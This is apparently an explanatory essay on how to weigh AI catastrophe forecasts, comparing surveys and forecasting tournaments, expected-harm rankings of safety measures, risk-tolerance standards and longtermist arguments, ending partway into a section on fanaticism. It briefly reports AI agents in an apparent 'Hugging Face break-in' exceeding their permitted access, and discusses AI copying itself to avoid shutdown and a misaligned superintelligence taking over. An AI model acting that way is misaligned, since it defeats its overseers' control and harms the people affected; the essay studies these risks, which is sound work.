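In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers who had published in leading conferences and journals (Grace et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). The median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean was about 16 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. The Delphi study reports means, so a few worried participants could have raised its results in the same way.

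Answers in the AI Impacts survey depended heavily on wording. When the researchers asked other respondents about the same outcome but specified that people's inability to control AI would be the cause, the median was 10 percent rather than 5. It should not have been higher, because an outcome cannot be more likely from one particular cause than from any cause. Respondents also gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50 percent chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. If a change of wording can move an answer by 69 years or double a probability, a difference between 5 and 10 percent in such surveys means very little.

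### Why specialists and forecasters disagree

Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar events have happened, and no technology has ever wiped out humanity. Specialists more often start from a mechanism, such as a capable system with the wrong goal. Past frequencies can be a poor guide to new kinds of risk, and a detailed story about a mechanism can seem more likely than it is. The gap is probably also wider because people who are concerned about AI are more likely to become specialists in its risks.

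In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) tested whether argument could narrow the gap between people worried about AI and sceptics. They brought together 11 of each and asked them to find the questions their disagreement depended on. By the end, neither group had moved much towards the other. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

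The discussion did show what the two groups disagreed about. Both thought very powerful AI was likely this century, but the sceptics expected slower change and more time for societies to adapt. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI, close to the worried group's 40 percent.

One of the most useful questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would report before 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't settle that question, because the agents stopped when OpenAI ended the test runs.

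| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues' panel, on dangerous capabilities | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2025 to 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | No date | 5% (median) |
| Specialists in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
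| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Rosenberg and colleagues' worried group | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 20% (median) |
| Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.12% (median) |

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on AI extinction probabilities at all, because they lack the basis that makes other probabilities trustworthy. A car insurer can count accidents among similar drivers (a reference class), and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from well-tested physics. AI extinction has no reference class, because nothing sufficiently like it has happened, and no tested theory connects what AI can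 do with the end of humanity. Forecasters therefore have to use personal judgement. People can reasonably trust a forecaster who has been right about similar questions before, but nobody can build up a record of predicting extinctions.

The forecasters would be hard to score, because survival would barely distinguish the two groups and extinction would leave nobody to compare them. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62 percent chance of surviving AI until 2100, and the specialists gave it 97 percent. If humanity does survive, someone who had thought the two groups equally credible should raise their confidence in the superforecasters only from 50 percent to 50.7 percent, after nearly eight decades of waiting.

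One reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stated probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they complement tools such as scenario planning. Tracking accuracy works for predictions that can be checked within a few years, but it doesn't solve the problem of scoring extinction forecasts.

A better reply is that a government cannot avoid acting on some probability. Suppose it would consider a licensing scheme for AI justified only if the chance of extinction were above 1 percent. If it adopts the scheme, it acts as if the chance is higher than that, and if it refuses, as if the chance is lower, whether or not anyone publishes an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restrictions on AI are likely to increase existential risk is also a judgement about probabilities, and it has no reference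 class either.

The reply is right, but it proves less than its supporters sometimes suggest. A government's refusal of a scheme implies only an upper limit on its estimate of the risk, and only if it thinks the scheme would work. Having to decide also doesn't make anyone's guess more accurate.

How much the unreliability matters depends on the decision. The tournament's two groups gave median estimates of 0.38 and 3 percent, so both have reason to support a measure that is justified at any risk above 0.1 percent, and neither has reason to support one that is justified only above 10 percent. They would disagree about measures with a threshold between the two medians, and the estimates are too unreliable to show which group is right. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible, which means policies with very low thresholds. That is sensible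 where such policies are enough, but some proposals, such as a long pause in AI development, are so expensive that a government would need a view on the probability.

The Delphi figures will be easier to test because they only run to 2030. Even at the minimum values, 10 percent for 18 risks and 5 percent for the other six, the probabilities add up to 2.1. The panel's estimates therefore imply that, on average, at least two of the 24 risks would reach the catastrophic level under business as usual. Overlap between the categories doesn't change this average, but it makes it more likely that either none or several will do so. Someone would still have to judge whether, say, a "global loss of privacy" had occurred, and whether governments had carried on as usual.

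### The record so far

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks predictions made in 2022 on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so the results give no general reason to prefer either group, but superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than specialists did. Specialists had given AI models a 21 to 44 percent chance of reaching the scores they did on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, while superforecasters had given them 7 to 20 percent. AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which specialists had given an 8.6 percent chance and superforecasters 2.3 percent.

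This is a reason to distrust confident claims that some ability is decades away. It's weaker evidence that specialists are better judges of AI, because anyone who habitually expects rapid progress would do well on four questions about a period of rapid progress. Some early AI researchers had the same habit and wrongly expected human-level machines within a generation.

The record is even less informative about forecasts of harm, which also depend on how people use the technology and how well others defend against it. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study already gave about a 90 percent chance of powerful AI by 2100. Raising that to certainty, with nothing else changed, would increase their estimate of catastrophe only from 0.12 to 0.13 percent. Faster progress could still make catastrophe more likely by leaving less time to prepare, but the test scores don't show by how much.

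Predictions of harm have sometimes been too high even when the technology advanced quickly. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, partly because it feared mass-produced fake news. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI was right that such models would soon write convincing text, but the harm did not follow as soon as it feared.

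Large harms from AI have been rare so far. A forecaster who always predicted that none would happen would therefore have an excellent record, but that record would not help anyone predict such a harm.

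## Comparing risks by expected harm

A funder or government with a limited budget chooses between measures, such as a filter on chatbots or a rule for gas turbines, and not between whole risks. The usual way to compare measures starts from expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size:

*benefit per unit of cost = probability × size × share of the risk removed ÷ cost*

The size of each harm can be measured in deaths or any other unit, as long as the unit is the same throughout. The probabilities must also cover the same period.

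### A worked comparison

All the figures in this table are invented. The measures cost the same, so cost doesn't affect their order. A life-equivalent is an amount of non-fatal harm that someone judges as bad as one death.

| Harm | Probability | Size | Share removed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored persuasion | Certain | 10,000 life-equivalents | 5% | 500 |
| Chemical attack | 2% | 1,000 deaths | 20% | 4 |
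| Industrial pollution | Certain | 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 300 |
| Loss of control | 1% | 8 billion deaths | 0.01% (one part in 10,000) | 8,000 |
| Self-replicating probes | Any | Nobody now alive | Any | 0 |

The measure that does the most good doesn't always target the risk with the largest expected harm. The expected harm from pollution here is ten times that from persuasion, but the measure against persuasion does more good because it removes a larger share of the harm. The measure against chemical attacks removes the largest share of all but achieves very little, since the expected harm is only 20 deaths.

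Loss of control ranks first by a factor of 16, so it would fall behind persuasion if its probability were below about 0.06 percent, which is lower than most forecasts. If an existential catastrophe killed everyone, the measure against loss of control would save 960 lives even at the 0.12 percent probability that sceptics gave in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, which still puts it ahead of persuasion. People whose probabilities differ by a factor of more than a hundred could therefore agree on the order of these measures, if they also agreed that the measure removes one part in 10,000 of the risk. If it removed only one part in a million, it would save only 80 lives at a probability of 1 percent and would rank below pollution.

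Probes score zero because any harm they do would probably come centuries after everyone now alive has died. That score depends on a moral choice to leave out future generations.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many charities and foundations use a version of this calculation with different terms. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines them as follows:

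- importance, or scale, is the good done for each percent of the problem solved
- tractability, or solvability, is the percent of the problem solved for each percent increase in resources
- neglectedness is the percent increase in resources that an extra dollar represents

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar, because the percentages cancel. Importance covers both the probability and the size of the harm. Tractability and neglectedness together give the share of the risk that an extra dollar removes.

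Neglectedness matters because people usually take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, meaning each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. Going from $10 million to $20 million would then achieve about as much as going from $10 billion to $20 billion, so an extra dollar would achieve about a thousand times as much in a field with $10 million as in one with $10 billion.

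Diminishing returns also mean that the table shows only where the next sum of money would do the most good, which may not be where all the money should go. If returns are logarithmic and spending on loss of control grew to 16 times its present level, another measure of the same cost would save only about 500 lives, no more than the measure against persuasion.

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* ranks the challenges of advanced AI first among global problems, partly because it estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important of these challenges. That count depends on how the problem is defined. It probably leaves out an engineer who makes a commercial chatbot follow instructions more reliably, though this work may also reduce the risk of losing control of AI. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that redefining a problem can make it look more or less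 pressing. For instance, malaria looks more pressing than "global health" because it is an especially promising part of global health.

A field can also be neglected for a good reason. *Against neglectedness* argues that the scheme gives neglectedness too much weight. Almost nobody works on preventing harm from self-replicating probes, but an extra dollar there isn't valuable if nobody knows how to spend it.

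### Large spending for people alive today

The table can rank measures, but it doesn't show whether any of them is worth its cost. To judge that, governments use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from how much people pay for small reductions in their risk of death, or how much more they must be paid to accept small increases. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

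In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023, later revised), Shulman and Thornley apply this method to AI, pandemics and nuclear war together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war, and calculate a combined risk of about 1.85 percent per decade. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

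Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and, they say, reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They assume the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting at 7 percent a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still 1.6 times the cost. With inputs they find more reasonable (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. They calculate that about 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive.

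This is a better argument for preparing for pandemics than for spending on AI. Most of the package's cost is for biological measures such as vaccines and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens. Shulman and Thornley can argue that preventing pandemics on the scale of COVID-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion, would be enough to justify that spending. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion, and they have no comparable precedent to cite for it. On the cautious assumptions, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about one chance in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but the chapter doesn't separately estimate what the AI measures would achieve. Ord's 10 percent also covers any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, whereas the calculation treats all of it as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

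The Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He reasons that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. He compares this with COVID-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent.

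In Jones's model, people decide how much of their income to spend on reducing a one-time risk of extinction that arrives in ten years. The baseline risk is 1 percent. Half of that risk would remain however much people spent, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. With no weight on future generations, the optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. The optimal amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, usually because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion (Gilson, 2026).

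The baseline result is inconsistent with its inputs, at least in the March 2025 version. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the model, this reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The paper appears to measure spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years, which would overstate the benefit tenfold relative to the cost. With both in the same units, even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety under the baseline assumptions, so the optimal spending would be zero.

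Large spending could still be worthwhile if it were more effective than Jones's baseline assumes. Spending 1 percent of GDP for a decade costs about $8,500 per person. That would pay for itself if it lowered everyone's risk of death by 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1 percent risk. Jones is right, as are Shulman and Thornley, that people don't need to care about future generations to have a reason to pay for safety. But neither calculation establishes how much to spend, because both assume how much risk the money would remove.

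### Harms without a common unit

The 10,000 life-equivalents for persuasion are a value judgement. Nobody can measure how many deaths would be as bad as an election decided by false claims, or a longer prison sentence caused by a biased score. Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, quotes the critics Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who write that people working on current harms start from civil and human rights. On that view, rights don't belong in the sum, because they aren't amounts of welfare that a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh.

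80,000 Hours treats a reduction of 0.01 percent in the risk of extinction as equivalent to saving 10 million years of healthy life every year, but calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and very sensitive to value judgements.

A partial solution is to calculate the exchange rate at which the decision would change. In the worked example, the measure against persuasion beats the one against loss of control only if the persuasion does as much harm as 160,000 deaths. People can still disagree, but about that specific claim. Someone who expects the persuasion to end a democracy might accept the figure, while someone who expects a slightly different election result probably would not.

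Governments can also treat rights as limits on what they may do, and use expected harm to choose among the remaining measures. Carlini mentions a proposal to make every computer chip report its calculations to an authority, so that nobody could secretly train a dangerous model. A government that treats privacy as a limit could reject this without putting a price on privacy. This approach works less well when others violate rights. No budget can prevent every case of discrimination by an AI system, so a government still has to decide how much to spend on prevention, which implicitly puts a price on avoiding discrimination.

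### Who bears the harm

Adding up harms also hides who suffers them. Three hundred deaths count the same whether they are spread across a continent or concentrated in one town. Carlini compares AI to a coal power plant, whose neighbours protest about soot while people far away protest about the climate. A total can include both harms, but it leaves out the neighbours' complaint that they suffer so that others can have cheap power. People could make the same complaint about Southaven, where most of the modelled deaths occur outside the state that let the turbines run.

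The choice of whom to count can matter even more. Shulman and Thornley's main calculation counts only American lives because it is meant to guide the American government, though they add that benefits to other countries are a further reason to act. An agency that used only the main calculation would give a measure no credit for protecting people in India from American AI agents.

Analysts can give extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off, though this requires another value judgement. Regulators of other hazards often set a limit on the risk to any one person, however large the total benefit. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). American aviation guidance instead sets a limit of one per billion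 flight-hours on failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

By the British standard, the pollution at Southaven could be too dangerous even though the total number of deaths is small. If all of the estimated 4.4 to 18 deaths a year occurred among the 116,000 people in the affected area, each person's annual risk would be between 1 in 26,000 and 1 in 6,400, and the higher of these is above the limit. The true risk to each person is probably lower, since fine particles travel a long way and some of the deaths would occur elsewhere.

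The same limits can be compared with forecasts of extinction. Spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, the specialists' median of 3 percent is about 1 in 2,600 per year, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is about 1 in 20,000. A British nuclear plant that posed the first risk would be unacceptable. One that posed the second would be within the limit but at about 50 times the broadly acceptable level, so regulators would expect its operator to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. These limits apply to individual risk, which is one person's annual chance of death. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes this from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people, for which regulators often set stricter limits.

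No equivalent standard exists for AI. Developers mostly use capability thresholds, such as Anthropic's CB-1, without stating what probability of harm they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no explicit risk tolerance in one developer's framework and recommended that the company state the maximum risk it would accept, in terms of probability and severity. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has publicly decided what failure rates are acceptable for high-risk AI, and some new uses have no accident record from which to derive an acceptable rate.

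Copying another industry's limit would not solve this. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes from precedents in aviation, medicine and nuclear power that no single approach fits every industry. For human extinction caused by AI, regulators would have only forecasts to compare with a limit. A limit also doesn't show which of two unacceptable risks a government could reduce more cheaply. It is most useful for setting a minimum level of protection for each person, with expected harm guiding spending beyond that.

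### The share that a measure removes

Forecasters have tried to estimate how likely most AI harms are, but there is often almost no evidence about how much of a harm a measure would prevent. 80,000 Hours says solvability is usually the hardest factor to score, because it requires anticipating the future. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of 0.1 percentage points by imagining a huge set of worlds that represents everything people are uncertain about. They claim that their measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds. This thought experiment makes the estimate easier to picture but adds no evidence for it.

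The evidence is much better for some present harms. Engineers can measure how much pollution catalytic equipment removes from a turbine's exhaust. Developers can run contained tests of AI agents with and without a safeguard, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody can similarly measure a safeguard's effect on the risk of an irreversible loss of control, and a safeguard that works on today's agents might fail on the more capable ones that would make such a loss possible.

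*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that people know more about tractability than they seem to. It assumes that doubling the resources for a typical problem gives a 10 percent chance of solving it. If returns are logarithmic, a problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach the same 10 percent. Most problems that people can solve at all are probably easier than that. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times easier than the typical one, and few important problems that easy remain. The tractability of most problems should therefore lie within a hundredfold range.

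The post's main exceptions are problems that nobody has a plan for solving, such as teleportation, and problems where returns are far from logarithmic. A commenter gives COVID-19 vaccines as an example of the second kind. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for delivering doses to billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a large difference. Loss of control may be an exception of the first kind if nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people, or of the second if only a very large programme could find out.

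Even where the argument holds, a hundredfold range is too wide to settle the worked comparison, in which the top two measures differ only by a factor of 16. A measure can also make a risk worse. Another commenter on the post cites Luke Muehlhauser, who funds work on AI policy, as saying that almost all the AI policy measures he examines are about as likely to do harm as good. Suppose the measure against loss of control either removes one part in 10,000 of the risk or adds the same amount. To beat the measure against persuasion, it would then need a more than 53 percent chance of reducing the risk. At 50 percent, its expected benefit would be zero, however many lives are at stake.

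### Extreme risks and extreme benefits

Any benefits of AI that a measure delays count against it. Carlini says people who train language models justify the models with extreme outcomes. Dario Amodei, for example, has written that AI could eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan. Carlini encourages readers who find the extreme risks fanciful to consider what benefits they expect from AI and whether those are worth the risks. He works at Anthropic, which Amodei runs, and says this should affect how people read his opinion.

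His point is a good reply to anyone who dismisses extinction as science fiction but defends rapid development by promising an end to disease, since both predictions assume AI far more capable than today's. It doesn't work against someone who expects AI to stop improving soon and therefore expects neither outcome. The two outcomes also need not be equally likely. A system that designs cancer drugs may need much less freedom to act than one that permanently escapes human control, so people could have some of the benefits without the risk.

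Taking both extremes seriously doesn't necessarily favour caution. In an earlier paper from 2024, Jones considered an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. He found that people could reasonably accept relatively large risks if the AI also reduced mortality. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If there were a 10 percent chance that AI would soon prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a week would lead to about 9,600 additional deaths in expectation, more than the 8,000 lives that the measure against loss of control saves in the worked example. A safeguard that doesn't slow AI down would not cause these deaths.

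## How much weight to give future generations and very small probabilities

The worked comparison of measures counted only people now alive, so preventing harm from self-replicating probes had no value in it. Longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future are a key moral priority in today's decisions, would count everyone who might ever live. Strong longtermists hold that these effects are the most important priority. As many of Baum's futurists argue, even a small chance of improving a large enough future then outweighs almost any benefit to people alive today.

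### From astronomical waste to strong longtermism

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost for every second that humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. It assumes the supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, the loss would be more than ten trillion potential lives a second. If computers could run human minds, it would be about 10²⁹ a second.

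Bostrom concludes from this that someone who wants to maximise total welfare should concentrate on safety rather than on developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1 percent of a billion. People today could speed up or delay settlement by decades at most.

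In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill frame this as a comparison of ways to spend money. They argue from three premises: future people count as much as present ones, there may be vastly many of them, and people today can predictably affect how their lives go. They put the expected number of future people (the probability-weighted average) at 10²⁴ or more. They also test a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴, which assumes 10 billion people a century for a million years, all on Earth.

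"The Case for Strong Longtermism" assumes that AI has at least a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 percent of such catastrophes. The spending would then lower the risk by at least one in 100,000. That is worth at least 10¹⁹ lives on the paper's main estimate of the number of future people, and at least a billion on its restricted estimate. Malaria bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $1 billion spent on them would save 250,000 people if the cost per life stayed the same.

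AI is the only one of Greaves and MacAskill's main examples that still beats bednets on the restricted estimate. Preparing for pandemics falls just short, and looking for asteroids falls far short. But the AI figures have the weakest support. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for them, whereas astronomers can count asteroids.

### Whether later lives count less

Someone with a pure time preference gives a benefit less weight merely because it comes later. At a rate of 1 percent a year, one death now counts as much as about 21,000 deaths 1,000 years from now, and the whole future of a stable population counts only as much as about 100 years of it would without discounting. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest rate would defeat their argument. Bostrom thinks his argument could survive some discounting, but at 1 percent a year, a benefit 10²⁴ times larger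 loses that advantage if it comes about 5,600 years later, so the vast populations would have to come soon.

The usual objection is that a date has no moral importance in itself. By the 1 percent rule, someone in 1026 should have saved one neighbour rather than 20,000 people alive today. According to Greaves and MacAskill, almost all moral philosophers reject pure time preference. Economists are more divided, and 38 percent of the specialists in one survey endorsed a rate of zero. Many other reasons for discounting don't apply to deaths. A government may value $100 less in 2126 because people will probably be richer then, but that doesn't make their deaths matter less.

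A more moderate view allows people to favour their contemporaries, much as they favour their families. To prefer bednets on this ground, someone would have to value one present life more than 4,000 future lives on the restricted estimate, or more than 40 trillion on the main one. Some people might accept the first ratio, though it is steep, but the second is hard to distinguish from ignoring future people altogether.

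### People who may never exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Never being born harms nobody on this view, so extinction would be bad only for the people alive at the time. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that extinction would cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives. He says that preventing it is "very important" on this view but doesn't automatically come before work on poverty or disease.

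Greaves and MacAskill reply that their argument doesn't rely on extinction. A superintelligent AI, or a dictator who controlled one, might rule a huge population for as long as civilisation lasted. Many people or digital minds would exist with or without such a ruler, and work on AI today could affect how well they lived.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen uses the non-identity problem to resist the conclusion that people *ought* to put the far future first. Any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations it changes who exists. People living under a future dictator could not complain that an earlier policy had made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning applies equally to climate policy, since most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not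 yet born, yet hardly anyone concludes that governments may ignore that damage.

The climate example is a good reason to reject the idea that we have duties only to particular, identifiable people. But the duty it supports is to whoever will live, and doesn't extend to making sure more people live. Someone can work to prevent permanent tyranny for the sake of future generations and, without contradiction, give no weight to the 10²⁴ lives that extinction would prevent.

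### Thorstad's model

High extinction risk reduces the amount of future there is to save. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad works out the consequences with a simple model from Toby Ord. In this model, every century of human existence has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*, and a century counts only if humanity survives it.

Let *W* be the expected value of the world today. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*. If it does, it has gained *v* and has the same prospects as before, so

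*W = (1 − r)(v + W)*, and therefore *v + W = v/r*

Now suppose someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk without affecting later centuries. The chance of survival rises by *f × r*, and survival is worth *v + W*. The gain is

*f × r × v/r = f × v*

The value of halving the risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it from 20 to 10 percent is worth half a century of human existence, and so is halving it from 2 to 1 percent. A higher risk gives people more danger to remove, but it also means that humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway. A reduction of fixed size is worth less when the risk is higher. If *v* is the value of one century, removing one percentage point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20 percent and 0.5*v* when it is 2 percent.

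This undermines the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but the work could still be worth funding. If a century contains 10 billion lives and the total risk is 20 percent a century, lowering it by one in 100,000 is worth 500,000 lives. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI imply that $1 billion would buy that reduction, so it would do twice as much good as the same sum spent on bednets.

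He also tests more generous versions of the model. Cutting the risk by 10 percent in *every* future century is worth only five-ninths of a century if the risk starts at 20 percent. Growth in the value of each century makes a bigger difference. If people settled space in all directions at a steady speed, that value might grow with the cube of time. Removing a tenth of this century's risk would then be worth about 60*v* at a risk of 20 percent, and about 75 million *v* at 0.2 percent. The model can therefore still give astronomical values, but mostly for people who think extinction is unlikely.

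### A dangerous period that ends

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then drops to a much lower level *s*. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *f × r*. Humanity must then get through the other *N* − 1 dangerous centuries before it reaches a safe future worth about *v/s*. The gain is roughly

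*f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v/s*

plus a small amount for the dangerous centuries themselves. The table gives Thorstad's results for removing a tenth of this century's risk when *r* is 20 percent.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

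The dangerous period therefore has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad gives the analogy of a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and should try to enjoy the time left.

Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its technology, but Thorstad finds no detailed account of how this would reduce the risk a hundredfold or more. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more precise, economic argument. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. But this assumes that societies spend their money sensibly and that consumption causes most of the risk. New technology is the more likely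 cause, and safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it.

Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from all natural risks combined at one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six from all risks. A misaligned superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably also reach a settlement on Mars.

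Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, which is the biggest gap in his argument as it applies to loss of control. A well-controlled superintelligence might prevent other catastrophes for as long as it ran. Even without such protection, much of the present risk may come from one event, the arrival of AI more capable than people. Surviving that event would remove that part of the risk, though later inventions could bring new dangers.

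Longtermists also do not have to be confident that risk will fall. If the table's most favourable case (160*v*) has a 1 percent chance of being right, and there is a 99 percent chance that risk stays constant (0.1*v*), removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 1.7*v*, or 17 times its value under constant risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply to Thorstad, makes a related point about uncertainty. Suppose the annual extinction risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 0.01 percent. Humanity can then expect to last 1,000 years in the first case and 10,000 in the second, which averages to 5,500. Averaging the two risks first would give only about 1,800 years.

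Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that correcting three common errors would put the value of reducing existential risk far below leading estimates. But arguing that risk will probably stay high isn't enough to support a low value, because even a small chance of a lasting fall in risk could make the work very valuable. He also has to show that such a fall is extremely unlikely, or that very small chances should count for less.

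### Cluelessness

The third premise, that people can predictably affect the far future, faces a different objection: the unforeseeable consequences of even a trivial act probably far outweigh the foreseeable ones. Going shopping, for example, can delay a driver by a few seconds, change which child the driver later conceives, and so change every generation after that. Greaves and MacAskill recount that the philosopher James Lenman used such effects in 2000 to question whether anyone can base decisions on the overall good.

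In 2016 Greaves replied that the objection goes too far when applied to everyday choices. Nobody has any reason to think that going shopping is more likely than staying at home to produce a future tyrant. The two possibilities cancel out in expectation, so people can decide based on the foreseeable effects.

This reply doesn't work where there are specific reasons on both sides. Research that makes AI systems follow instructions may prevent a takeover, but it may also make them more profitable and so bring dangerous ones sooner. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to say that safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed, and their argument needs only a small difference. If $1 billion had a 51 percent chance of lowering the risk and a 49 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected value would fall by a factor of 50, which hardly matters when the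 starting point is 10¹⁹ lives. But if the chances were the other way round, the expected harm would be just as large as that benefit.

Greaves and MacAskill raise a similar worry that a longtermist in the Middle Ages might have spent money on spreading Christianity, perhaps by force, without ever considering the benefits of science. They answer that people can only act on what they know, and can allow for possibilities they haven't thought of. This answer makes the donor's choice reasonable, but gives no reason to expect that the choice did any good.

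Their better reply is that some outcomes last. The effects of most acts fade or become impossible to trace, but an extinct species doesn't return. A superintelligent ruler might be almost as permanent, since it wouldn't age and could copy itself and its goals. If the world may soon settle into one of these states, people only need to judge whether an act makes that outcome less likely over the next few decades, without forecasting the year 100,000.

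That question is far easier, though the disagreement about AI policy shows that it is still hard. The reply also depends on Thorstad's variable, because survival, unlike extinction, is a lasting state only if later risks are low. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent a century, a species that avoids extinction now can expect to survive only about four more centuries.

### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

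Suppose you can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, 1,000 times as many as the safe choice, but it will almost certainly save no one. In decision theory, fanaticism means preferring such a gamble however small the chance, provided the payoff is large enough.

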